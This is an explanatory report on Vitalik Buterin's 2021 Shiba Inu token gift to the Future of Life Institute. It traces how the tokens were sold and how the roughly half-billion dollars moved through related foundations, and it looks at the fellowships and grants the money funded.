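# Vitalik Buterin's 2021 donation to the Future of Life Institute and what became of the money

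## What did Buterin give, and how did joke tokens become half a billion dollars?

In May 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, gave the Future of Life Institute (FLI) a large holding of Shiba Inu tokens (SHIB). FLI is a US nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from powerful technologies, especially artificial intelligence. SHIB is a cryptocurrency that an anonymous developer launched in August 2020 as a joke on Dogecoin, which also began as a joke. FLI recorded the gift as worth about $665 million and sold the tokens for roughly half a billion dollars. On its *Finances* page, FLI calls the donation "large and unconditional" and describes Buterin as its largest donor "by far". In 2026 Buterin said he had expected the tokens to bring in far less, and he criticised how FLI was using the money.

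Five people, including the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, founded FLI in 2014. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million for research, which paid for what FLI describes as the first academic grant programme in AI safety. The organisation stayed small. ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute* page, which collects FLI's Forms 990 (the annual public financial returns of US charities), shows that from 2014 to 2020 FLI never spent as much as $3 million in a year and reported no salaries. In 2020 it spent $468,809 and finished the year with net assets (what it owned minus what it owed) of $2.36 million.

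### Where the tokens came from

SHIB has a supply of one quadrillion tokens. Its creator, known as Ryoshi, sent half to Buterin's publicly known Ethereum address without being asked and locked the other half in Uniswap, an exchange that runs as software on Ethereum. According to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin donates more than $60M to charity after selling meme tokens*, the makers of SHIB and at least two other dog-themed tokens saw such a transfer as close to "burning" tokens, which means destroying them by sending them to an address that nobody can use. Buyers could then believe that no insider held a large, cheap supply. Buterin already owned about $1.3 billion of ether, Ethereum's own currency, and the makers seem to have assumed that he would leave the tokens alone.

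Ryoshi admitted this was a gamble. McGregor, Lau and Mukherji (2021), in *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?*, quote Ryoshi's mock white paper: "There is no greatness without vulnerability." Ryoshi wrote that SHIB would survive as long as Buterin did not sell.

Buterin thought the other motive was publicity. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Vitalik Buterin* episode, recorded a few weeks after the donations, he recalled that a project called Tellor had put about $50,000 of its tokens into his wallet in late 2020, and that its supporters had then advertised him as a backer. He sold those tokens publicly. SHIB's makers instead sent their tokens to his cold wallet, whose private key (the secret number that controls the money) he kept off the internet. McGregor and colleagues relay Ryoshi's claim that this happened in August 2020, while CoinDesk put the transfer only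 weeks before the donations.

The laptop with the wallet was in Canada, and pandemic travel rules kept Buterin from getting to it. He had also split the key into two numbers, each on a piece of paper, and kept one with him and the other in Canada. Once he realised the tokens were priced in the billions, he had his family read out their number over the phone, added it to his own on a new laptop, and moved his ether to a safer wallet before moving anything else.

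On 12 May 2021 he started selling. According to The Block, he sold 660 billion SHIB through Uniswap, along with batches of two similar tokens, Akita Inu and Dogelon Mars. He also withdrew 13,291 ether of liquidity from Uniswap, which made up most of the 15,719 ether (about $63 million) he ended up with. He sent 13,292 ether to GiveWell, a nonprofit that assesses charities, and smaller sums to several other groups, including 1,050 ether to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk. He gave 500 ether and 50.6 trillion SHIB to CryptoRelief, a fund for India's COVID-19 crisis that the crypto entrepreneur Sandeep Nailwal had set up that April.

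Four days later he sent more than 410 trillion SHIB, 90% of what remained in his wallet, to a dead address, according to CoinDesk's *Vitalik Buterin Burns $6B in SHIB Tokens* (2021). In a note attached to a transaction, he promised the other 10% to a charity he had not yet chosen that shared CryptoRelief's aim of "preventing large-scale loss of life" but had "a more long-term orientation". He added that he did not want to be "a locus of power of that kind".

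That charity was almost certainly FLI, although on the podcast Buterin spoke only of "another group" that had received a batch and would want to announce itself. He named FLI in a March 2026 post. According to the summary in *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI...* (Malwa, 2026), Buterin split his remaining SHIB in half between CryptoRelief and FLI after the gift to GiveWell. No published record of the transfer to FLI has turned up, so its size has to be estimated. If 410 trillion tokens were 90% of the wallet, the remaining 10% was about 45.6 trillion. That is close enough to CryptoRelief's 50.6 trillion to be consistent with an even split, and the two gifts together come to about a fifth of the original holding, which matches the 20% Buterin mentioned on the podcast.

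### Why paper value is not cash

Headlines about these gifts gave their paper value, the number of tokens multiplied by the latest market price. That price comes from the last small trade, so it is a poor measure of market depth, the amount a holder can sell before the sale itself pushes the price down sharply.

One can calculate the effect exactly on an exchange like Uniswap. Traders there trade against a pool of two assets, and the software sets the price by a constant-product rule, which keeps the product of the two quantities the same after each trade (ignoring fees). The following numbers are illustrative and do not describe the actual SHIB pool.

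Suppose a pool holds $20 million of ether and SHIB of equal value. Counting the SHIB at its price before the sale, the product is 20 × 20 = 400. Someone now sells SHIB with a paper value of V million dollars. The SHIB side grows to 20 + V, so the ether side must shrink to 400/(20 + V), and the seller walks away with the difference:

20 − 400/(20 + V) = 20V/(20 + V) million dollars.

For V = 20, the seller gets $10 million, half the paper value, and the price of SHIB in the pool falls to a quarter of what it was. For V = 180, the seller gets $18 million, a tenth of the paper value, and the price falls by 99%. A holding with a paper value of $665 million would bring $19.4 million. The proceeds can never reach $20 million, however many tokens the seller puts in, because the pool holds only $20 million of ether.

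The real market behaved much like this. The Block noted that Buterin's gift of Akita Inu tokens to another project had a paper value of $443 million but would have fetched only around $5 million on Uniswap. His own sales on 12 May suggest the same. At the price The Block used, 660 billion SHIB had a paper value of about $14 million, but his sales of all three tokens together produced only some 2,400 ether, or less than $10 million, after subtracting the withdrawn liquidity. Over the same 24 hours SHIB fell 30%, Akita Inu 50% and Dogelon Mars 73%, though the news that Buterin was selling must account for part of that.

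Buterin recalled in 2026 that he had expected FLI to cash out $10 million to $25 million. That expectation was plausible, because a single pool of the size in the example would pay about that much. He was less definite in 2021, when he said on the podcast that the dog tokens were worth $7 billion "on paper", but that he had no idea whether the market would crash after $1 million or $10 million of sales, or might absorb $200 million.

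### How FLI could get so much more

The calculation above assumes one pool and a single sale. A seller who can wait can raise more if new buyers arrive between sales. In the same illustrative pool, selling SHIB with a paper value of $100 million all at once brings in $16.7 million. Selling it in ten lots of $10 million brings in a total of $66.7 million if new buyers return the pool to its starting point after each lot. The proceeds then depend on how much new money keeps arriving, and are no longer limited by the ether in the pool on a given day.

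A great deal of money was flowing into SHIB in May 2021. CoinDesk reported that its price had risen nearly 900% in two weeks and that Binance and Huobi, two of the largest exchanges, had just listed it. Their customers could buy SHIB without using Uniswap, so a large seller had several markets to sell in. Buterin had also destroyed about 40% of the total supply, so buyers no longer had to fear that he would sell it.

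There is no known public account of who sold FLI's tokens, on which exchanges, or over what period. CryptoRelief's sale is much better documented, and it involved a similar number of the same tokens in the same year, so it is the best available guide to what was possible.

Nailwal told Financial Advisor in May 2021 that the fund would sell a little each day to avoid driving down the price, because many small investors had put their savings into the coin. The Block reported that June that the fund sent its tokens to Wintermute, a London market maker (a firm that trades continuously on many exchanges). Wintermute sold them and returned stablecoins, which are tokens pegged to the dollar, and other firms changed those into dollars. By the time of that report, the fund had converted more than $275 million. Circle's *How Wintermute is using USDC to convert crypto into life-saving equipment* says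 Wintermute kept selling through the general crypto crash of late May without putting extra pressure on SHIB, but Circle issues one of the stablecoins involved and was advertising its use. CoinMarketCap, a price-tracking site, later described seven separate sales between May and September.

Within weeks of the donations, Buterin said on the podcast that he had talked to some of the charities and was impressed by how much they had raised. He added that he would probably have done better himself if he had consulted traders.

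### Reconciling the figures

Sources give different figures for the gift. The donor-tracking site InfluenceWatch gives $665.8 million, the value of the tokens when FLI received them. Buterin's figure of roughly $500 million is his recollection, five years later, of what FLI got by selling them. FLI's Form 990 for 2021 shows how the two figures are related.

| FLI in 2021 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Net assets at the end of 2020 | 2.4 |
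| Contributions received | +670.5 |
| Investment income | +2.6 |
| Loss on assets sold | −123.6 |
| Spending | −16.1 |
| Other changes | +1.2 |
| Net assets at the end of 2021 | 537.1 |

The $670.5 million covers all of that year's donations, so everyone other than Buterin gave less than $5 million in total. A charity that receives tokens records them as income at their market value that day, regardless of what they later sell for. If FLI received 45.6 trillion SHIB, $665.8 million works out to $14.60 per million tokens, slightly below the price of about $16 when CoinDesk reported the burning. FLI therefore seems to have recorded the gift at full market value, with no discount for the difficulty of selling it.

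The loss of $123.6 million is the difference between the book value of the assets FLI sold and what it received for them. If the whole loss came from SHIB, and FLI sold every token before the end of the year, the sale brought in about $542 million. Neither condition is certain. ProPublica's summary gives one net figure for all sales, and FLI may have put some of the proceeds into other assets that lost value before it sold them. In that case, the tokens brought in more than $542 million. Buterin's round number is a little lower than this estimate, but about the right size.

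The $537.1 million is everything FLI owned at the end of 2021, after its debts and the year's spending. That was about 228 times what it had owned a year earlier, and FLI parted with most of it during 2022. The total was not all cash, since it included the investments FLI had bought by then, at their year-end value.

CryptoRelief's results make FLI's figures easier to believe. The news site DL News, which traced the fund's transactions and bank records, found that it realised $464 million from a gift initially worth about $1 billion, and CoinMarketCap reported $463 million. The fund's own running total in mid-October 2021 was lower, at about $430 million from all donors; the sources do not explain the difference. FLI kept around 80% of its gift's paper value and CryptoRelief about 40%, mostly because the gifts were valued at different starting prices. CryptoRelief's were worth almost $22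 per million tokens at the price The Block used on 12 May, while FLI booked its own at $14.60. CryptoRelief ended up with about $9.20 per million tokens, and FLI with $11 on Buterin's figure or $11.90 on the estimate from its tax return.

Neither CryptoRelief nor FLI sold at the peak. SHIB surged again that autumn, and CoinMarketCap calculated that CryptoRelief's tokens would have been worth $1.6 billion at one point, or about $32 per million tokens. FLI had probably sold most of its SHIB before the surge, since selling it then would have produced a large gain and FLI reported a loss.

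## Where is the money now, and who controls it?

FLI no longer holds the money. It started 2022 with net assets of $537.1 million, ended the year with $11.6 million, and has ended every year since with less than that. The largest known share went to the Lightcone Foundation, a Nevada charity that FLI established in 2022 and whose four directors all sat on FLI's board. (Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, is a different organisation.) The foundation now pays for almost everything FLI does. Nearly half of what FLI gave away in 2022 went to recipients not named in any known public document.

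### How $537 million became $11.6 million

The Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position*, available in the German parliament's lobby register, account for the whole fall. The figures below are rounded, so they do not add up exactly.

| FLI in 2022 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Net assets at the start of the year | 537.1 |
| Donations, dividends and interest | +4.4 |
| Losses on investments | −150.8 |
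| Grants to charitable organisations | −372.7 |
| FLI's own programmes and management | −6.3 |
| Net assets at the end of the year | 11.6 |

Donations made up only $21,898 of the income. The investment losses equaled 28% of the opening sum, in a year when shares, bonds and cryptocurrencies all fell. FLI published a single net figure, so outsiders cannot tell which investments lost money. If FLI gave much of the money away early in the year, it lost more than 28% on what it kept.

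FLI's Form 990 for the same year shows a loss of only $90.0 million, according to ProPublica's summary. The closing balance matches the one in FLI's own accounts, but the two documents treat losses differently. Form 990 subtracts only realised losses (on assets sold) from the year's revenue. It lists unrealised losses (on assets not sold) separately, in the reconciliation of the opening and closing balances. FLI's own accounts combine both on one line, and the unrealised part was about $60.8 million. FLI had only $11.4 million of investments left in December, so most of the unrealised loss probably relates to assets that had lost value by the time FLI gave them away unsold.

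FLI told the public much less about that year. Its *2022 Annual Report* (2023) lists $4.4 million in spending on "FLI activities" and about $10,000 in income, with the difference "covered out of our endowment". The report includes selected grants, the largest for $1.1 million, but omits the transfers that had emptied FLI's accounts.

### Where the $372.7 million went

Form 990 requires a charity to name every US organisation that it gives more than $5,000. Kindora, a fundraising site, republishes these lists, but its list for FLI has the wrong years. The correct years can be worked out from figures on Grantable, a similar site, which counts five US grants in 2022, four in 2023 and twelve in 2024, and calculates that the total amount fell 29.7% from 2023 to 2024. Only one way of assigning the grants to years fits those figures, and it gives the following for 2022.

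| Recipient in 2022 | $ million | Share of grants |
|---|---|---|
| Lightcone Foundation | 162.6 | 43.6% |
| Future of Life Foundation | 25.0 | 6.7% |
| Improve the News Foundation | 3.0 | 0.8% |
| Biocomplexity Survival Alliance | 1.1 | 0.3% |
| Good Ventures Foundation | 0.2 | under 0.1% |
| Recipients not named | 180.9 | 48.5% |

The two largest entries are reliable, because both recipients reported receiving exactly these sums. About 51% of the money can therefore be traced, nearly all of it to organisations that share directors with FLI.

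The missing $180.9 million most likely went abroad. Charities report foreign grants by region, without naming recipients. For example, FLI's 2024 return, reproduced on the filings site Siviq, lists $665,111 for sub-Saharan Africa but not who received it. The obvious candidate for the 2022 money is Future of Life Institute Europe, in Geneva. Lightcone's first return lists it as a related organisation, gives its activity as "grantmaking", and names FLI, Lightcone and the Future of Life Foundation as the bodies that control it. No known document shows how much it received, if anything. But a gift of that size to an independent foreign charity would have been more than 150 times the largest grant in FLI's annual report, and someone would probably have announced it.

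### The Lightcone Foundation

Lightcone's 2022 return, also on Siviq, describes a pool of investments with no staff. It received $162.6 million, all from related organisations, of which $112.6 million came as publicly traded securities. After making a $10 million grant and losing $5.6 million on the value of its investments, it ended the year with $147.7 million, including $129.5 million in publicly traded securities, $11.6 million in stakes in private companies, $6.5 million in hedge funds and $100 in cash. Its four directors were Max Tegmark, the president; FLI's executive director Anthony Aguirre, the secretary; Meia Chita-Tegmark, the treasurer, who is married to Tegmark; and Jaan Tallinn.

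Lightcone's most recent available balance is $174.4 million, according to Kindora. This is probably the balance at the end of 2024, because the same page includes $21.05 million that FLI received that year, though it also lists some impossible years. The balance is higher than in 2022, even though Lightcone gave away $46.0 million in between. FLI put in another $6.5 million in 2023, so about $66 million must have come from investment gains or other donors. Share prices rose strongly in 2023 and 2024, and a portfolio made up mostly of shares could have earned most of that amount.

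Just over half of the $46.0 million went to FLI. Improve the News Foundation, a related charity that works on access to unbiased news, got $8.0 million, and the Beneficial AI Foundation, another related body, got $1.9 million. Nearly all the rest, $10.75 million, went to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

This last charity runs donor-advised funds. A donor to such a fund gives up the money permanently and the charity legally owns it, but the donor can keep recommending where it should go. Lightcone set one up with its $10 million grant in 2022 and told the tax authority that it "closely advises and monitors" the distribution. FLI had given the same charity $10 million in 2021, according to Intellispect, another filings site. It is not certain that the later $10.75 million also went into the fund.

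The sponsor of a donor-advised fund reports the grants from all its accounts together, so outsiders usually cannot tell which account paid for a grant. One of the few clues is in FLI's 2022 report, which lists $1 million for the Foresight Institute, $450,000 for the University of California at Berkeley and $170,000 for the University of Southern California. Each is listed as an "amount recommended", the usual wording for grants from donor-advised funds. FLI's returns for 2022 and 2023 do not list these among its own US grants, so a donor-advised fund probably paid them.

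### The Future of Life Foundation

FLI's other large US transfer in 2022 created the Future of Life Foundation, whose stated approach includes "developing and supporting institutions" that reduce large-scale risks. According to its return on Siviq, it had the same four directors as Lightcone, received $25,025,000, and spent nothing that year because it had just started. It is unclear how much of that money it still has.

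Some online databases list further grants from FLI to this foundation in 2023 and 2024, almost certainly in error. The amounts listed are larger than all the grants in FLI's audited accounts for those years, and none of FLI's four US grants in 2023 or twelve in 2024 went to the foundation.

The error probably comes from FLI's legal status. FLI and Lightcone are both "supporting organisations" of the Future of Life Foundation, a category for charities that exist to serve another charity. Such organisations must report how much support they gave, and a database that treats this figure as a payment can list a grant that was never made. In 2024 FLI reported $17,399,051, its entire spending for the year, reasoning that everything it does furthers the mission it shares with the foundation. Lightcone did the same in 2022, reporting $10 million of support for the Future of Life Foundation although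 the money had gone to the Silicon Valley Community Foundation.

### How the money comes back

FLI has little income of its own. Its *Audited Financial Statements* for 2023 and 2024 show that most of its contributions in those years arrived as investments, which it sold as it needed cash. The amounts match the grants in Lightcone's list. According to FLI's *Financial Statements* for 2025, Lightcone provided 99% of revenue that year, giving $45,197,838. All other donors together gave $36,821.

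| $ million | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions to FLI | 0.02 | 4.9 | 21.1 | 45.2 |
| Of which from Lightcone | 0 | 4.25 | 21.05 | 45.2 |
| FLI's spending | 379.0 | 16.3 | 17.4 | 46.2 |
| FLI's net assets at year-end | 11.6 | 1.2 | 5.1 | 4.3 |

FLI therefore keeps very little in its own name. The $4.3 million it had at the end of 2025 would have covered about five weeks of that year's spending. Over three years, Lightcone has sent back $70.5 million, about 42% of the $169.1 million FLI had given it.

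In 2023 FLI gave Lightcone $6.5 million, about 70% of all the grants FLI made that year, and received $4.25 million from Lightcone. Adding up FLI's yearly grants to measure its charitable work counts such transfers as if the money had reached an outside recipient, and counts the same dollars again when FLI gets them back and spends them.

### In what sense it is an endowment

On its website, the Future of Life Institute reports "limited fundraising" in 2025 and says "funds functioning as an endowment" covered the gap between income and spending. But its audited accounts show a gap of only $0.8 million, because they count Lightcone's grant as income. The website's description makes sense if FLI and Lightcone are treated as a single organisation with shared savings.

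Funds functioning as an endowment, also known as a quasi-endowment, are money that a charity's board has chosen to hold for the long term but can later decide to spend in full. In a donor-restricted endowment, the donor requires the charity to preserve the gift and spend only what it earns, or a set portion each year, and the board cannot cancel that condition on its own. Buterin attached no conditions to his gift, so any endowment made from it must be a quasi-endowment. FLI's accounts for 2025 accordingly classify all its net assets as free of donor restrictions.

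In its 2022 tax return, Lightcone classified its entire $147.7 million as donor-restricted. FLI presumably set the restriction, since the money came from FLI, but the return does not describe it. Charities must also state on Form 990 whether they hold a donor-restricted endowment or a quasi-endowment, directly or through a related organisation. Lightcone answered no for 2022, and FLI answered no for 2024. Those answers are hard to reconcile with the website, unless FLI means only that it uses the money like an endowment and has never formally designated it as one.

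FLI has no right to the money either, as far as the public documents show. Lightcone's directors decide each year how much to give FLI, and they can favour other organisations. This matters little in practice while largely the same people sit on both boards.

### Why a charity would arrange things this way

FLI does not appear to have explained its reasons publicly. One common reason for using a separate foundation is that it can concentrate on managing investments while the operating charity hires staff and runs programmes. Another is to protect the savings, since money that belongs to a separate legal body is harder to reach if somebody sues the operating charity or it runs into debt. A foundation also makes it easier to start new organisations, because it can fund them directly without making them projects of FLI.

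Tax law may also have been a motive. US law normally treats a charity that depends on one or a few donors as a private foundation, which has to pay out roughly 5% of its assets every year and owes tax on its investment income. After Buterin's gift, FLI's funding plainly fit that description. Supporting organisations avoid this classification, however few donors they have, because they serve another public charity. FLI's 2025 accounts cite the relevant provision.

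The drawback is that outsiders have to piece the finances together from several returns, which come out at different times. FLI's accounts for 2025 appeared in June 2026, while the latest known balance for Lightcone is a year older. A Swiss body files no Form 990, and money that goes through a donor-advised fund can be traced only as far as the fund's sponsor.

### How long the known money would last

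Lightcone had $174.4 million at the end of 2024 and gave FLI $45.2 million in 2025. Subtracting that amount and adding FLI's own $4.3 million gives a rough estimate of $133 million between them at the start of 2026. FLI spent $46.2 million in 2025, and at that rate the money would run out in late 2028.

This assumes that Lightcone earns nothing on its investments and gives money only to FLI, and that the unnamed 2022 recipients contribute nothing. It also leaves out the Future of Life Foundation and the donor-advised funds. The next table changes one assumption at a time.

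| Assumption | Available at the start of 2026 ($ million) | Runs out |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 133 | Late 2028 |
| Lightcone also gives others $10.3 million a year, its average for 2023 and 2024 | 123 | Early 2028 |
| Investments return 7% a year from 2025 | 144 | Mid-2029 |
| The untraced $180.9 million is intact and available to FLI | 314 | Late 2032 |

The rate of spending matters as much as any of these. FLI spent only $17.4 million in 2024, and at that pace $133 million would last until 2033. At its 2025 pace, FLI is using up about a third of the known money each year. An endowment meant to last indefinitely typically pays out around 5% a year. To sustain its 2025 budget at that rate, FLI would need about $924 million, which is more than Buterin's tokens were worth on the day FLI received them.

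## What has the money paid for?

On 3 June 2021, less than three weeks after Buterin destroyed most of his SHIB, the Future of Life Institute announced a grants programme worth $25 million over several years. It credited the money to Buterin and "the Shiba Inu community". The grants were meant to reduce existential risk, the risk of events that would cause human extinction or permanently and drastically limit humanity's future.

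FLI wanted to work on this directly, for example through research on keeping powerful AI in line with human interests. It also wanted countries to cooperate more, because it expected humanity to "flourish or flounder together". The programme therefore covered nuclear war, engineered pandemics, autonomous weapons and media bias that feeds nationalism. It was so broad that almost anything FLI has funded since could count towards the $25 million.

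The plan was for Shiba Inu Grants to pay for projects and Vitalik Buterin Fellowships to pay for people, possibly starting with high-school summer programmes. The fellowships went ahead for PhD students and postdocs, but the Future of Life Institute's *Grantmaking work* page has no programme called Shiba Inu Grants. It lists grants by year or subject, including three from 2021, five from 2022 and eight from 2025. The approximate value of five other rounds is known.

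| Round | Grants | $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of nuclear war (announced 2022) | 10 | 3.0 |
| Grants to institutions, 2023 | 16 | 8.6 |
| AI for development goals, and global AI institutions (2024) | 16 | 0.24 |
| AI-driven concentration of power (2024) | 13 | up to 4.0 |
| Grants to institutions, 2024 | 6 | 4.2 |

The 2023 figure is the sum of the awards in the Future of Life Institute's *Annual Report 2023* (2025), and the $4.2 million is the sum of those in its *Annual Report 2024* (2026). The $4 million limit comes from a Northwestern University notice to applicants. Together these rounds come to about $20 million. FLI does not appear to have published a total for the programme. If all of FLI's grants count, the total passed $25 million by the end of 2025, because that year's grants alone exceeded that amount.

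### The Vitalik Buterin fellowships

FLI opened the fellowships in 2021, and the first fellows started in 2022. According to *Announcing the Vitalik Buterin Fellowships in AI Existential Safety* (2021), a forum post by someone helping to run them, the PhD fellowship was for students applying to start in 2022 and for existing students who had no other funding for AI existential safety research. FLI runs the fellowships with the Beneficial AI Foundation, a related organisation. FLI does not say on either fellowship page who chooses the fellows.

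The Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* page defines the institute's own term, "AI existential safety", in two parts. The first is analysis of how AI could most plausibly cause an existential catastrophe and which research could make that less likely. The second is technical research that could help bring the risk down to "extremely low levels", such as working out what happens inside a machine-learning system, if that helps to predict dangerous behaviour, or designing AI objectives that do not reward deceiving human overseers or amassing resources.

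Applicants can include work on preventing collisions between self-driving cars, or on making AI systems more capable, only if it is part of a coherent plan to reduce existential risk.

A PhD fellow receives:

- tuition and fees for five years, with a possible extension
- a stipend of $40,000 a year at universities in the US, UK and Canada
- $10,000 for research costs such as travel and computing
- invitations to meet other researchers in the field.

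FLI also refunds shortlisted applicants' fees for applying to up to five PhD programmes. Postdocs get $80,000 a year and the same research fund, according to FLI's *Technical Postdoctoral Fellowships* page. The University at Albany says the funding lasts up to three years. Postdoctoral applicants must find a mentor, usually a professor, who promises in writing to support their research, according to Harvard University's *Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellowship in AI Existential Safety* page.

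Fellows must also pledge to donate half of their gross pay, including shares and bonuses, if within two years of finishing they join a company that is racing to build artificial general intelligence and is not pushing for strong binding regulation. Both the fellow and FLI must approve the charity. The pledge names Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, and it applies even to jobs on their safety teams, because FLI considers such moves "a net negative for humanity".

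FLI presents the pledge as a way to build a research community without financial conflicts of interest. It also discourages a common career path, since these companies employ many safety researchers. People who hope to work there have a reason to seek funding elsewhere, so the pledge may affect who applies as well as what fellows do afterwards.

| Class | PhD fellows | Postdoctoral fellows |
|---|---|---|
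| 2022 | 8 (four at UC Berkeley; others at MIT, ETH Zurich and Cambridge; one now at Toronto) | 1 (UC Berkeley) |
| 2023 | 3 (Cambridge, Carnegie Mellon, UC Berkeley) | 1 (MIT) |
| 2024 | 2 (Stanford, Oxford) | 2 (Oxford; one with no university given) |
| 2025 | 2 (Stanford, UC Berkeley) | 0 |
| 2026 | 2 (Washington, Oxford) | 0 |

The total is 17 PhD fellows and four postdocs. FLI now lists one of the 2023 fellows, Yawen Duan, in the class of 2026 at Oxford. The table keeps Duan under 2023, where FLI still listed Duan in August 2026.

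The scheme is currently closed. Its last deadlines were in November 2025 for PhD students and January 2026 for postdocs, and FLI is not taking applications in autumn 2026. FLI says it is pausing to "reassess its direction" and has given no date for reopening. The pause also covers a newer PhD fellowship in US–China AI governance.

At current rates, stipends and research funds for all 21 fellows would cost about $4.6 million if everyone stayed for the full term. Tuition for the PhD students would add $3.4 million, assuming an average of $40,000 a year. The total, about $8 million over roughly a decade, is less than a fifth of what FLI spent in 2025.

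### What the fellows have done, and what an evaluation could show

Stephen Casper, a 2022 fellow at MIT, looks for weaknesses in language models. His papers include one on "red teaming", the practice of deliberately provoking a model into harmful output so that developers can learn how it fails. He also wrote *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) with a group that included two other fellows, Xin Cynthia Chen and Usman Anwar. It examines the problems with a standard way of training chatbots, in which people rate answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer.

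Zhijing Jin, from the same class, studies how language models reason about moral questions and behave in groups. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), which Jin co-wrote, tests whether groups of AI agents can share a limited resource, such as a stock of fish, without using it up.

Jin is now an assistant professor at the University of Toronto and is the only fellow whose later job FLI lists. For the others it gives at most a university, so readers can't tell from the list how many have finished or whether any joined the companies named in the pledge.

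FLI credits its fellows with "a deep and lasting impact", but no evaluation of the programme appears to be public. The PhD page lists 15 papers, 11 of them from Jin's group. The results section of the postdoctoral page reads "No results to show yet", four years after the first postdoc was due to start. These lists are probably incomplete, and a paper count would be weak evidence of impact anyway, because the same people might have done similar work without FLI's money.

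That is a serious problem for a scheme whose fellows study at universities such as Berkeley, Stanford and MIT. Strong computer science students there can often get funding from a supervisor, their department or another fellowship. FLI's money may have given them more freedom to choose a topic, or it may have made no difference. The case for funding existing students is stronger, because they qualify only if they have no other funding for AI existential safety research.

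A useful evaluation would compare fellows with applicants who narrowly missed out. FLI should be able to identify those applicants, because it refunds application fees for everyone it shortlists. Suppose that five years later 80% of fellows and 60% of the near misses were doing AI safety research. Of the 17 PhD fellows, roughly 14 would still be in the field, and the fellowship would account for about three of them. With groups this small, though, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance. Interviews with applicants about their other offers and how the money changed their choice of topic might be more informative than the statistics.

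### Where the rest went

FLI's other spending has grown much faster. The figures below come from ProPublica for 2020 and from the audited accounts for later years. They leave out 2021 and 2022, when transfers to other funds and foundations made up most of the total.

| $ million | 2020 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grants to charities | – | 9.2 | 7.3 | 26.7 |
| Marketing and communications | – | 1.0 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
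| Payroll | 0 | 2.6 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| Legal and professional fees | – | 1.9 | 2.0 | 4.4 |
| Contracts and awards | – | 0.7 | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Other | – | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Total | 0.47 | 16.3 | 17.4 | 46.2 |

Grants fell in 2024 only because the 2023 figure includes the $6.5 million transfer to Lightcone. Excluding that transfer, grants rose from $2.7 million in 2023 to $7.3 million in 2024, and total spending rose from $9.8 million to $17.4 million. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 accounts disclose no grants to related organisations, so most of that year's $26.7 million probably went to outside groups.

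Marketing and communications spending grew sixfold in two years, but nearly all other spending grew too. Its share of total spending, again excluding the Lightcone transfer, rose from 10% in 2023 to 11% in 2024 and 13% in 2025.

FLI's 2024 tax return, on Siviq, names the US organisations it paid that year. These were the largest.

| Recipient in 2024 | $ | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | 2,470,096 | Five sponsored projects, including research on nuclear war |
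| International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | 1,500,000 | General support |
| Federation of American Scientists | 750,000 | AI and global risk |
| CAF America | 619,861 | University research on nuclear war |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative | 365,000 | Support for an AI safety centre at UC Berkeley |
| Foresight Institute | 247,000 | A course on imagining future worlds |
| Wise Ancestors | 169,000 | Conserving biodiversity |

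The Silicon Valley Community Foundation passed its money on to recipients including Encode, a youth group that campaigns on AI policy; Tarbell, which funds journalism about AI; and The Elders, a group of former world leaders founded by Nelson Mandela. Those three grants totaled $694,160, according to FLI's annual report. If FLI paid them in full that year, about $1.8 million was left for nuclear war research and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in AI governance.

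The nuclear research examines how a nuclear war would cause fires in cities, damage the ozone layer, and affect crops and food supplies. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Receives $1.5 Million Grant on The Artificial Intelligence / Global Risk Nexus* (2024) describes an 18-month project on how AI affects nuclear deterrence, biological threats, military autonomy and cybersecurity. FLI paid half of that grant in 2024.

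The biodiversity work is harder to connect with AI. Wise Ancestors is a conservation platform with FLI's executive director on its board. According to Kindora, the Biocomplexity Survival Alliance's $1.1 million grant in 2022 was to launch it.

Much less is known about 2025, although FLI gave away more than three times as much. Its *2025 Grants* page describes eight awards without amounts, so the largest recipients cannot be identified. They include general support for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, film and television projects by HITRECORD, a faith-based initiative in Utah, a "Pro-Family, Pro-Human AI" project, and fellowships for people starting careers in European AI policy. FLI's tax return for the year should list the US recipients.

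### Has FLI moved from research to advocacy?

Buterin later complained that FLI had turned towards political advocacy, but it is hard to tell from the accounts whether that is true. "Grants to charities" covers both Encode's campaigning and university research on crops. The general support for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI could pay for advocacy or research, since the group promotes research and also tries to shape policy.

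FLI's spending outside grants is just as mixed. Its two highest-paid contractors in 2024 were Mithril Security, which received $1.45 million for research and development on securing computer hardware, and Bryson Gillette, a communications firm, which received $1.12 million. The categories have also changed. FLI's *2023 financial statement* gives a grants total $657,759 higher than the next year's accounts do, and those accounts list almost exactly that amount separately as contracts and awards.

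FLI's annual reports divide the spending by purpose. Policy research, outreach and advocacy rose from $2.2 million in 2023 to $5.3 million in 2024, while scientific and technical education and outreach fell from $3.2 million to $2.1 million. This is a clear shift towards policy, though the policy category includes research. The 2025 accounts do not give this breakdown. Only $277,827 of the 2024 spending went on outside lobbying fees, but US tax law defines lobbying narrowly, as attempts to influence particular legislation, which excludes most public campaigns about the dangers of AI.

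The grants FLI highlighted are better evidence of a change. In 2023, $4.6 million of the $8.6 million went to groups doing or directly supporting technical research on AI safety. The largest awards were $1.86 million for FAR AI, which runs research projects too big for most universities, and $1.4 million for a team at the Alignment Research Center that was building tests for dangerous AI abilities. None of the six grants highlighted in 2024 went to such a group, and only a few of the eight from 2025 were for any kind of research.

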